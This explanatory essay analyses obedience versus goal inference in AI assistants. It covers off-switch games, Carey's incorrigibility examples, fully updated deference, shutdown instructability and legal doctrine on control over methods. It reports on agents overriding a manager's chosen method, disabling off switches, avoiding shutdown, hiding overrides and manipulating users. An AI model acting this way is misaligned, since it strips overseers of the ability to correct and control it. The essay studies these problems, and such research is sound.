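An assistant that always obeys has an advantage of exactly zero, so any assistant with a positive advantage must sometimes disobey.

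Their first theorem is that the best possible assistant never has a negative advantage. It can always do what the human ordered, so if it picks the option with the highest expected reward, given every order so far, it does at least as well on average as it would by obeying. Because the reward in their model is a weighted sum of an action's features, with θ supplying the weights, the assistant can find that option using only the average of θ across its beliefs.

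In the second case at the clinic, the agent expects the manager to ask for batches about 22% of the time. Each time she does, it gains about 1.3 points on average by copying the database anyway. Its autonomy advantage is therefore about 0.29 points per task, and it averages 9.7, compared with 9.4 for an obedient agent. But this average covers two kinds of manager. Those who care about speed gain about half a point from the agent's independence, because it ignores their slips. Those who care about checking score 4 instead of 8.6, and proponents of the control view object that these managers can never get batches by asking once. The obedient agent is better by Oberman's measure, which counts only what a person can guarantee for herself.

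By the third theorem, the optimal assistant follows every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. A perfectly rational manager who cared about speed would never ask for batches, so her request for them would prove that she cared about checking, however unlikely the agent had thought that was.

The second theorem covers what happens as orders accumulate. If the assistant's estimate of θ converges on the truth, its autonomy advantage converges on the largest possible value, which is the average gap between the human's orders and the best orders she could have given. Its obedience converges on the probability that her order is optimal. An assistant that knows exactly what she wants can work out the best action without her, so it follows her order only when that order is the best one. If she gives the best order 90% of the time, the assistant follows 90% of her orders and overrides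 the rest.

By then the assistant would do the same thing whatever she ordered. The theorem therefore supports the control view's claim that instructions have less effect on what an assistant does as its inference improves. It also shows why someone might not mind this, since in the limit the assistant always does what is best by her own standards.

Milli and colleagues checked these results in simulations with 10 possible actions, 10 features and β at 2. They drew the human's preferences and the features of each action from normal distributions. The assistant did better than a blindly obedient one, and its advantage approached the maximum. Its obedience fell over time until it followed only the optimal orders. With more error-prone humans, the advantage ended up larger but took longer to grow because their orders gave less information about what they wanted.

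The simulated assistant used a *maximum-likelihood estimate*, looking for the preferences that would make the orders so far most probable and ignoring what it had believed beforehand. If the strength of the preferences is limited, it follows a noisily rational human's first order as long as some set of preferences would make that order the best choice. At the clinic it would import the records in batches in all three cases, because a manager who cares about checking is always more likely to ask for batches. An inferring assistant's obedience therefore depends partly on a technical choice by its developers. Milli and colleagues want assistants to err on the side of obedience for now, because the assistants' models of people will contain mistakes.

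The theorems also depend on the reward not including the manager's order. In this simplified model, the reward depends only on the state of the world, the assistant's action and θ. Doing what she asked therefore has no value beyond that of the action itself, so the model assumes that the intrinsic version of the control view is false. In the original assistance game, the reward can depend on both players' actions, so it can include a value for being obeyed. If the manager valued being obeyed at more than about 1.3 points, whatever else she wanted, the agent in the second case would import in batches. Someone who holds the inferred-goal view can accept this, and the disagreement is then about how much people value being obeyed.

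### Why an uncertain assistant lets itself be stopped

So far the agent could only obey or override. It could also propose the direct copy and wait for an answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine with a similar choice. The machine can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or tell the human what it intends and let her switch it off. The action is worth U to her, which may be negative, and switching off is worth zero. The machine is designed to do whatever is best for her but is uncertain about U.

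Its incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus that of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead. A rational human allows it when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so by waiting the machine gets the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. The incentive to wait is therefore never negative, and it is positive if the machine considers both signs of U possible. Nobody has to program the machine to accept being stopped. It has a reason to wait because it is uncertain about U and can learn about it from her decision.

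The clinic figures show how the incentive fades. If importing in batches takes the place of switching off, a direct copy is worth 3 points more than batches when she cares about speed and 5 points less when she cares about checking.

| Remaining belief that she cares about checking | Copy at once | Propose a copy and wait | Gain from waiting | Gain if she wrongly refuses one good copy in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
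| 0.21 | 1.32 | 2.37 | 1.05 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 2.60 | 2.85 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| 0.01 | 2.92 | 2.97 | 0.05 | −0.25 |

The first row describes the agent that overrode her after its belief rose to 0.21. If it could ask her, it would do better to propose the copy than to go ahead with it, unless the interruption reduced the score by more than a point. This is an important defence of the inferred-goal view, because an assistant that reasons this way will often consult people instead of overriding them. But as the agent becomes surer of what she wants, the gain from waiting shrinks towards zero. If she also makes mistakes, the gain becomes negative, and the agent does better on average by not giving her the choice.

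Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a machine whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

The first term is the benefit of her judgement. It grows with the machine's uncertainty and with π′, which measures how quickly her probability of allowing an action rises as the action gets better for her. The second is what the machine would expect to lose if her interventions were random, where Pr(C) is the probability that she corrects its best guess. When the machine is nearly certain, the first term is close to zero, but the second remains if she is error-prone. A machine that is certain waits for her decision only if she is perfectly rational. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which clearly shouldn't let the child switch it off.

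Making a machine less certain than its evidence warrants might preserve its incentive to accept human oversight, but it also makes the machine less useful, because it will more often fail to pick good actions to propose. In simulations, the machine performed best when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced performance more when the machine had more actions to choose from, which suggests that incentives for oversight will be harder to create as an AI's decisions become more complex.

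In the model, the machine also has no source of information about U except the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn about U from them, and then decide for itself. An agent that can read the manager's email and past requests has such sources, and a more capable agent will learn more from them.

Later work has kept the central result while changing its assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original normal distributions and model of human error as typically unrealistic, and works out the machine's choice for arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the human send messages about her preferences, and confirm that a machine leaves its off switch enabled only if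 it is uncertain about what she values. The view therefore protects a person's power to stop an assistant for as long as the assistant has something to learn from her.

### Assistants that anticipate people

For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut the computation by an exponential factor, but games still had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, solved a game with more than 10^400 possible goals.

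In their game, a person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only she can see the finished design, and she gives the assistant no instructions, so it has to work out the design from what she builds. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

A standard reinforcement-learning method failed at this. Early in training most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict the design and the person's next moves, and used those predictions to search ahead for the actions that would help most on average. With a simulated human partner, the resulting assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the number of blocks the human had to place or break from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate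 a human expert built about 3%.

They then had 16 people each build a house alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human helper. Participants rated the assistance-game assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistance-game assistant responded to correction. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the others. The person had more control over the result because breaking one block replaced several instructions.

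The study has little bearing on control over means, however, because the score depends only on which blocks are in place. If a participant wanted to build the roof herself, or to finish one wall before starting the next, the score didn't reflect it. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, and they warn that such an assistant may have an incentive to stop the human from acting so that it can act instead. The shared reward removes that incentive, but it is no higher when the human does the work herself.

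They also argue that assistance games would make language models more honest. An assistant trained on people's ratings can benefit from looking successful, so it has a reason to hide an override they wouldn't like. One trained on whether it achieved what the person really wanted gains nothing from fooling her. This works only if the score covers everything she wanted, including any preference about method.

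*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to language-model agents. Its agent, REVOIR, writes several guesses about what the user wants, scores how well each fits the conversation, and simulates what would happen if it asked a question or acted immediately. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of a simulated user's preferences, compared with 44% for an agent trained to ask clarifying questions. It also asked roughly a fifth as many questions.

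REVOIR often calculated no advantage in asking first when the user could easily correct its answers afterwards. That is sensible for a system that has only answered a question. Correcting a mistake across 4,000 patient records takes far more work, so an agent doing the same calculation would have more reason to ask.

Some systems infer goals without taking the decision away from the person. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The robot infers what she is trying to do and adds its own movements, but her inputs can override them. By contrast, *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) proposes that a robot steer people towards situations where different goals call for different next moves, so that it can identify their goals sooner. This may help the robot serve them, but it gives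 them less say over how they do their own part of the work.

### Requests as deliberate signals

Most of these assistants learn from what people do. A request for a particular method is different because the person makes it to influence the assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly account for this. Their assistant assumes that the human has planned what both of them will do and that an instruction states a few important steps of that plan. It infers which plans and goals would make the instruction likely, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal. It uses the named step as evidence of the plan but doesn't have to follow it.

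Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how much can depend on recognising a signal as deliberate. In their example, a human and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The short shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one on top and one at the side, in either order. The human moves next and wants the short shape, but the robot thinks the tall one more likely.

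She places a block at the side. An ordinary inferring robot calculates how likely this would be if she were working alone. She would always do it for the short shape and half the time for the tall one, so a prior belief b in the short shape becomes 2b/(1 + b). If b was 0.25, it rises only to 0.4. The robot still rates the tall shape as more likely and puts its block on top, which completes the wrong shape. If she had started with a block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, with the same result. Whenever b is below one third, nothing she does on her turn can get her what she wants. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because a perfectly rational person building the tall shape alone would also have been willing to start at the side.

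Their solution is a robot that assumes she has anticipated its reaction. Suppose she expects a somewhat unpredictable version of the ordinary robot, which usually but not always does what it thinks best. With a prior of 0.25 and a moderate amount of unpredictability, she expects about 1.8 points from starting on top and 1.2 from starting at the side if she wants the tall shape. If she wants the short shape, she expects 0.8 from the side and −0.2 from the top. Her best opening move therefore depends on which shape she wants. A robot that understands this can take a block at the side as proof that she wants the short shape, whatever it believed before, and it places its own block beside hers.

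This gives the person the kind of guarantee that supporters of the control view want, without abandoning inference. Whatever the robot believed at the start, she can get either shape by making the right move. The same reasoning applies at the clinic if the manager knows that the agent will make a direct copy unless she says otherwise. If she wanted speed, she would have no reason to mention batches. An agent that knows this should treat her request as near proof that she wants to check the records, even if it had put the chance at 5%. Her choice of method is decisive because they both understand that she made it on purpose.

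Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is optimal only if each goal has its own signal, sending that signal has no downside for the person, and she is close to perfectly rational. They leave open what happens when one action is the best signal for several goals. Ordinary requests will often not meet these conditions. A manager who asked for batches out of habit, without knowing that a direct copy was possible, would send the same signal without meaning it. The agent would then spend two days importing the records when she would have been glad to have them in an hour.

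## When the assistant's model of the person is wrong or incomplete

An agent can only infer preferences that its model of people can represent. So far, the agent at the clinic has known that some managers want to check each batch, and has only had to infer whether this manager does. Suppose instead that its developers never thought of checking, so the agent assumes that every manager cares about speed. Its model is then *misspecified*, meaning it leaves out or distorts something the principal cares about, or how she chooses.

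With the values used earlier, a direct copy is worth 10 to a manager who cares about speed and 4 to one who cares about checking, while batches are worth 7 and 9 respectively. The misinformed agent always makes the direct copy. The agent calculates that this gains 0.55 points per task over obedience, because some managers who want speed ask for batches by mistake. But if one manager in five cares about checking, the agent loses 0.49 points per task compared with obedience. Blind obedience does better once more than about 11% of managers care about checking.

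Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They gave some robots too few features (properties of an action that might matter to the human) and others irrelevant extra ones. The robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Those with extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. Their advantage over it approached the maximum in time, because they learned from the human's orders that the extra features didn't matter. Milli and colleagues therefore advise developers to err towards a more complex model.

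### Orders that no preference can explain

Their Lemma 1 shows how a missing feature can make an order useless. They call an order undominated if some set of preferences in the robot's model would make it the best choice. A robot that acts on its own estimate of the human's preferences can follow only undominated orders, because it always picks the best action for some set of preferences in the model.

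Suppose the clinic agent scores each method on speed and accuracy, weighted by how much the manager cares about each. The direct copy is faster than the batches and equally accurate. Accuracy adds the same amount to both scores, so the copy scores higher if speed has any positive weight.

The framework allows negative weights, and a negative weight on speed would make the batches score higher. An agent might then follow the manager's order because it had concluded that she likes delay. On her next job it could choose the slowest method, even if that method gave her nothing to check.

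Adding a third method rules out even this explanation. Suppose staff could retype the records by hand, just as accurately, in three weeks. The direct copy is best if speed has a positive weight, and retyping is best if the weight is negative. The batches fall between the two in speed and are never better than both, so the agent has no reason to choose them. Milli and colleagues give an abstract example of the same kind, in which three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the robot never follows an order to take the middle one.

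In the earlier calculations, the manager could get her batches by repeating the order. Here she can't. If the three methods score 1, 0 and −1 for speed, and w is the weight on speed divided by β, the probability that she orders batches is

P(batches) = 1 / (e^w + 1 + e^−w)

This is highest when w is zero, where it equals one third. Each repetition therefore makes the agent more confident that she hardly cares about speed. But the formula has the same value for w and −w, so the agent never learns from her orders which way she leans. If it started out thinking that people are more likely to prefer speed than delay, it will go on making direct copies however often she asks.

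A wrong estimate of β, the measure of how error-prone the person is, can do less damage. The probability of an order depends on the ratio between the person's preferences and β. A robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate and assumes a β twice the true value will therefore also estimate preferences twice as strong, and will rank the actions exactly as it would with the correct β. The theoretically optimal robot lacks this protection, because it combines the order with its prior belief, and β determines how much the order counts. That is why raising β from 2 to 10 made the clinic agent override the manager. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people aren't noisily rational. For example, no value of β describes a manager who asks for batches out of habit and so makes the same mistake every time.

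### A trial period of obedience

Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot should obey at first and use that time to test its model. The procedure has four steps:

1. The robot carries out each of the first B orders.
2. For each order, it estimates the human's preferences from that order alone and works out which action the estimate favours.
3. It calculates the share of orders that match the favoured action. A robot using the maximum-likelihood estimate should follow nearly every first order if its features are right, so this share should be close to one.
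4. If the share falls below a chosen threshold, the robot obeys from then on. Otherwise it starts to act on its estimate from all the orders so far.

In simulations with a ten-order trial, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when no features were missing.

The test would work at the clinic with three methods. If the manager asked for a direct copy in four of ten trial jobs and for batches in the other six, the agent could explain only the four orders for a direct copy. It would conclude that its model was missing something and defer to her permanently.

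A simpler remedy is to mix the robot's policy with an obedient one. The robot obeys its nth order with probability c_n, which falls towards zero as n grows, and otherwise acts on its own estimate. Mixing keeps the robot obedient while it has little information and doesn't reduce its eventual advantage if its model of the person is right. If the model is missing a feature, however, mixing only postpones the disobedience.

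The test has a weakness too, because it catches only orders the model can't explain. If there are two methods and negative weights are allowed, "she enjoys delay" explains every request for batches, so the agent passes. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) reports the same limitation in a related method. Its robot estimates its "situational confidence", which reflects how well any preferences it can represent explain a person's behaviour. When confidence is low, the robot learns less from the person. In experiments with a robot arm, this helped the robot recognise human input it couldn't explain. But a wrong model sometimes fits the input fairly well, and the robot then mistakes the missing preference for slight noise. The method also can't distinguish a wrong list of preferences from a wrong model of how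 people make mistakes.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a worse case, in which an agent can't tell a good action from a bad one and always carries out the bad one. During the trial, the agent sees the human choose what it predicted every time, so it passes and then does the wrong thing forever. A clinic agent would be in this position if its records listed both batch imports and direct copies as "migrate records".

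The trial also covers only the jobs that come up during it. A manager who spends the trial having the agent send appointment reminders has no reason to ask for batches.

### Adding a preference for control

Defenders of assistance games can reply that developers should add what is missing, since the game's reward can place value on both having a chance to check and being obeyed. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, goes further and defines rewards over whole histories of what each side observed, said and did. Such a reward could depend on whether the agent switched methods when the manager changed her mind after the seventh batch.

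The simplest version adds a bonus for using the requested method:

total value = value of the result + w × (1 if the agent uses the method she requested, otherwise 0)

The agent then overrides her only when it expects another method to gain more than w. If she values control at 5 points and a direct copy would gain 3, the agent copies in batches, as she asked.

Larger gains from overriding an instruction can outweigh the bonus for following it. Suppose the bonus is 5, and overriding one standing instruction would gain 3 on each of two migrations. If the bonus counts once per instruction, the agent would gain 6 and lose 5, so it overrides the instruction. Developers could award the bonus separately for each migration, but they would then have to decide how to divide every job into parts.

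Errors in the agent's estimates can also outweigh the bonus, and this becomes more likely as the agent considers more alternatives. Suppose every alternative is just as good as her method, but the agent's estimates of their value contain normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best-looking of ten alternatives will seem about 3.1 points better than her method, and the best-looking of 50 about 4.5 points better. A bonus of 4 would usually keep an agent that considers ten alternatives from departing from her method, but it usually wouldn't stop one that considers 50, even though none of the alternatives is better. An agent with an accurate model of its own errors would discount these estimates, but it may be wrong about its errors too.

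Someone who holds the inferred-goal view may see no problem with overriding a person's chosen method when the gain is real. If the person values control at 5 points and another method gains 8, the override leaves her better off by her own standards. But both figures are the agent's estimates, so she keeps control only while the agent judges it worth more to her than the other method's gain. Since the agent could also propose the better method and wait for her answer, a large gain is mostly a reason to ask, unless asking would take too long or she is likely to refuse by mistake.

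### Weight, priority or constraint

A large enough gain can always outweigh a fixed bonus for following the person's method. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines the same problem for shutdown commands. It starts with an agent that adds a bonus γ to any option that complies with the command. To guarantee compliance, γ must exceed the most the agent could gain on its task by disobeying. If the agent has several tasks, γ must exceed the combined gain, and there is no limit to how many tasks an agent may have. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 7 equals infinity plus 10, so the agent could no longer tell a good way of obeying from a bad one.

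Their solution is a strict priority, which mathematicians call a lexicographic ordering because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. The agent first compares options by whether they comply with the command, and compares how well they do the task only if they tie. No gain on the task can outweigh compliance, but the agent still does the task as well as it can within the command. The term "non-Archimedean" in the paper's title refers to preferences of this kind, in which no amount of one good can match even a small amount of another.

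Nayebi gets much the same effect from ordinary weights by limiting how much any task can count. His agent gives the most weight to deference, followed by access to its off switch, truthfulness, avoidance of irreversible effects, and finally the task. If the task score always stays between −10 and 10, disobedience can gain at most 20 on the task, so a deference reward that exceeds 20 by enough to cover the other terms makes deference a strict priority. But the agent can't distinguish a very good result from an even better one when both are above the limit. Nayebi also proves that if the agent learns these scores with small errors, the probability of a violation stays below a bound that shrinks with the errors.

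In his model, deference means waiting for a human to allow or stop a proposed action. The clinic agent could defer in this sense by proposing a direct copy and waiting, so the manager would have a veto, but the agent wouldn't have to start with her method.

Developers can also use a constraint, which removes every disobedient option before the agent compares the rest. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) proposes a shutdown algorithm of this type. A constraint and a strict priority lead to the same choice as long as the agent can obey. They can differ when it can't, such as when the manager asks for batches of 200 records and the import tool accepts only 150.

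| How the instruction enters the agent's objective | Another method looks far better | The tool accepts only 150 records | Obeying carries a small risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Overrides her if the gain exceeds the weight | Makes the direct copy, since no option earns the bonus | Weighs the risk against the gain |
| Strict priority | Uses her method | Makes the direct copy, unless the priority also counts how close each option comes to her request | Reduces the risk at any expense |
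| Constraint | Uses her method | Has no permitted option, so it must stop or ask | Rules the option out, if the constraint demands certainty |

A strict priority based only on whether the agent obeyed works badly in the second case, because all the remaining options are equally disobedient and the agent picks the fastest. Running 27 smaller batches ranks first only if keeping her checks also counts toward the priority.

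The last column is a serious difficulty for both strict methods. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must never kill anyone and so refuses to drive out for coffee, because driving always risks a fatal accident. They consider shutdown an easier case because the command is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. They expect strict priorities to be much harder to apply to vaguer instructions, though not impossible. By that standard, "wait after each batch until I approve it" is a good candidate for strict priority, but most details of how someone describes a job are not.

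An agent may also fail to learn the priority from data. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the value of shutting down depends on what the person has commanded. If the training data leaves out the command, the agent learns whichever option people preferred more often, and then always favours shutdown or always resists it. Similarly, an agent trained on people's ratings of finished work, with no record of the method each person requested, would learn which methods are popular but not to use the one a person asks for.

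People may also have no complete ranking for the agent to learn. Suppose the manager values both speed and checking but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. If she has to choose, she may ask for batches one time and a direct copy the next. An agent that assumes she has a single ranking will conclude from this that she makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot certain of that ranking will never defer to such a person, even though her choices are reasonable.

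They suggest letting people say they can't compare two options. The agent keeps separate scores for speed and checking, and treats one option as better only if it scores higher on both. The direct copy scores higher on speed and lower on checking, so the agent has no grounds for preferring it. This gives the control view a stronger argument than the bonus did. The manager is making a choice with her request rather than revealing a preference she already had, so there is no right answer for the agent to infer until she makes it.

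### Errors in the objective itself

All of these schemes depend on developers writing the agent's objective correctly. Carey uses a series of small games to show what happens when they don't. In the first game, a parameter θ describes what the human wants and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, so it gains 2 points if θ is 0 and loses 50 if θ is 1. A second action always gains 1. The agent has the correct formula 90% of the time. In the other 10%, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, so the agent calculates 2 + 52θ.

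Even when the faulty agent is completely uncertain about θ, it has no reason to follow the human's orders, because by its formula the first action is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1. In 5% of games the agent is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50 points whatever she orders. This lowers her average by 2.5 points per game, which is more than the other games can add to it.

A similar error at the clinic could make the agent count the manager's wish to check as a point in favour of the direct copy. The better she explained why she wanted batches, the more the agent would favour the copy. The theorem that an inferring assistant does at least as well as an obedient one doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the agent updates its beliefs with a correct model. More evidence about θ won't correct the error either, because the agent treats its formula as certain.

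Carey then adds an off switch. The switch makes no difference if the agent decides for itself whether to obey, because the faulty agent ignores the shutdown command too. If programmers hard-code the agent to obey that command, the human can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it does anything else. The human then gains 1 point in 90% of games and nothing in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

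This works only if the agent can't avoid the situation in which she can use the switch. When Carey gives the faulty agent a way to avoid that situation, it does so. A large reward for shutting down makes even the correct agent shut down, so it achieves nothing. Carey also tries utility indifference, which means giving the agent exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. The outcome then depends on trivial details, because the faulty agent accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce its reward and avoids the switch if that would slightly increase it. The same danger applies to an agent that must obey any instruction about method, since it may have a reason to start work before the manager can give one.

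Carey's preferred solution is a small, simple module that shuts the system down on command. Programmers should be able to verify its code, so that it works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. A module can be small if it only has to recognise "stop", but judging whether the agent was importing records as the manager intended would take much of the understanding that Carey wants the module to do without. Some instructions about method are still simple enough for separate software to enforce. The clinic could deny the agent direct access to the new database, or have a program hold each batch until the manager approves it.

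### What happens when the assistant has finished learning

As the off-switch game showed, deference that comes from uncertainty fades as the agent learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and others call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the problem as the institute's reply to Stuart Russell, whose group at Berkeley developed assistance games.

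An agent that is uncertain about its goal may do better by learning what people know about that goal and then acting without them than by accepting their correction. Suppose the clinic agent starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the manager cares about checking. A direct copy is then worth 8.8 points on average, and following her order is worth 9.3. If the agent could first read her emails and past requests to learn exactly what she wants, and then choose the method itself, it would expect 9.8. After that, it would learn nothing new from her order. An agent that foresees this also has a reason to avoid being stopped before it has finished learning.

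Making her preferences impossible to learn wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent then couldn't learn them from her order either and would have no reason to defer.

The loss of deference may not matter if the agent has learned the manager's wishes correctly, including how much she wants to be in charge. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* accepts this but points out that the agent may be certain and wrong. In its example, an AI is convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When they beg for chocolate, the AI decides that they are embarrassed by their plain tastes. The AI can explain away every protest, so the person cannot correct it by protesting.

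*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only what that colour is. Uncertainty makes an agent consult people only on questions that its model leaves open. A clinic agent that was sure about the direct copy but unsure about the timing would ask the manager only whether she preferred morning or evening.

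Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot, which treats a person's actions as deliberate signals, responds to people more than an ordinary robot that infers their goals, even when its model of them is inaccurate. This helps when the robot is overconfident about which of several known goals a person has, but not when the person's goal isn't on the robot's list, because no signal stands for that goal.

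*The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference from uncertainty requires the agent's uncertainty about its objective to match the evidence, and requires the agent to treat human interventions as reasonably rational signals of that objective. The paper also describes an alternative from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which developers reward deference during training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown. On his account, this could plausibly make *corrigibility*, a readiness to accept correction, a stable trait. Such deference wouldn't depend on what the agent still had to learn, so it needn't fade as the agent learned more about the person.

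### From shutting down to choosing a method

Carey and Everitt don't rely on uncertainty either. They ask what an agent must do for its user to control one decision, whether the agent shuts down. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time that people spend talking to it. It might talk a user out of leaving, or open a new window after she has told it to stop. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

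- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down properly whenever the user tells it to, including in situations where she normally wouldn't.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect to be worse off if it continued.
- **Caution:** shutting down doesn't leave her worse off on average than a neutral level, which they set at zero. Without this condition, an agent could make itself too important to switch off.

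They prove that such an agent never harms the user on average. A vigilant user says stop whenever she should expect continuing to be worse than shutting down, and an obedient agent then stops. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The user's average utility is therefore at least as high as if the agent always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down gives an average of at least zero.

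Carey and Everitt also study what would happen if the user changed her mind. An agent is *non-obstructive* if, had the user's wishes changed and her requests changed with them, she would still do at least as well as under shutdown. They prove that an agent is non-obstructive for every change that leaves the user vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

An agent can shut down exactly when it should and still leave the user without control over what it does. In one of their examples, an agent manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what she asks, but it shuts down at the right times because it has worked out what she wants. If she came to want simply to be obeyed, it would fail her every time. This is a formal version of the control view's objection that the user gets good results as long as her wishes stay the same, but can't change what the agent does by telling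 it to.

The proof of benefit can be adapted to a choice between two methods, because it doesn't depend on one of the options being a shutdown. Here, "import in batches" takes the place of "shut down". If the manager insists on batches whenever she should expect a direct copy to be worse, and the agent always uses them when she insists, she will do at least as well on average as if the agent had used batches every time.

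But an agent that is obedient only about shutdown gives a manager little control over methods. Suppose that for a manager who cares about checking, a direct copy is worth 4 points, batches are worth 9, and stopping is worth nothing. Once the agent has ruled out batches, a vigilant manager can let the copy go ahead, because shutting the agent down would lose her the 4 points as well. The agent could override her choice of method on every job and still be shutdown instructable. Carey and Everitt note that their definition allows an agent to manipulate people's instructions about matters other than shutdown, provided it does enough good to make up for it.

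They chose shutdown partly because they think solving it is likely to be key to handling arbitrary instructions, since a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction. Instructions about method are harder in at least two ways. There are many possible methods, and often none is a safe default. The user also has to be more vigilant, because she can't object to a change of method until she notices that the agent has made one. Most people in Yang's experiment sent the altered letter, and a silent substitution would give the manager even less to notice.

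Carey and Everitt acknowledge a practical problem with their algorithm. Vigilance and caution depend on what the user truly wants, and if developers could write that down, they could build an agent to pursue it directly. They suggest approximations, such as training agents to spell out the consequences of their plans or to prefer actions with small or reversible effects.

Obeying the manager doesn't depend on her values in this way. An agent can check that it used the import tool and kept each batch to 200 records or fewer without knowing why she wanted either. It can therefore follow her method even when its model of her is badly wrong, though it still has to understand the instruction well enough to leave her time between batches.

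## How law and the professions divide goals from methods

The control view's central claim can be tested against human practice, because people have long delegated work to one another. American courts distinguish control over methods from control over results, and a good deal of money depends on the distinction. If the two were the same, courts would have no reason to distinguish them.

### The manner-and-means test

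*Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a statue that a Washington charity for homeless people commissioned from the sculptor James Earl Reid in 1985. The charity came up with the scene, a modern Nativity with a homeless family huddled on a steam grate, and chose the title. Its members visited Reid's studio in Baltimore, and when he proposed suitcases or shopping bags for the family's belongings, they insisted on a shopping cart. The charity later wanted to take the statue on a fundraising tour, but Reid thought the material was too weak for the journey and refused to hand the statue over. The two sides had never discussed copyright, and both then registered it.

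Under American copyright law, an employer owns what an employee creates as part of the job, while an independent contractor usually keeps the copyright. In Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid, a charity and the sculptor it had hired, James Earl Reid, both claimed the copyright in a sculpture. The trial court sided with the charity because it had directed enough of Reid's effort to get what "they, not he, wanted". The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that anyone who commissions a work has a right to specify what it will be like, so control over the product doesn't make the maker an employee.

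The court looked instead at whether the hiring party had the right to control the "manner and means" of the work, along with a dozen other factors, none of them decisive. Reid had a skilled occupation, used his own tools and studio, set his own hours and hired his own assistants, and the charity couldn't assign him other projects. He was therefore a contractor, even though the charity had controlled the result in detail, including the shopping cart, because it hadn't controlled how he made it.

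The case is good evidence that the two kinds of control are distinct, but weaker evidence that control over methods is valuable, because the court was only working out what Congress meant by "employee".

Liability depends on the same test. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of the common law that courts consult for guidance, defines an agent as an employee if the principal controls, or is entitled to control, how the work is done. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. That scope includes any work the employer assigned, but excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A clerk who ignored the clinic manager's batches and copied the whole database would still be doing the assigned job for the clinic's benefit, so the clinic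 could well be liable for the harm, even though the manager had asked for a method that would have limited it.

In both areas of law, the right to control is what counts, even if the employer seldom uses it. An employer who lets experienced staff work as they please can still tell them to stop. Oberman's measure of power likewise does not depend on how the assistant actually behaves. The court's own reason was more practical, because if copyright depended on how closely the charity had actually supervised Reid, neither side would have known who owned the statue until the work was nearly finished.

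### Instructions and the reasons behind them

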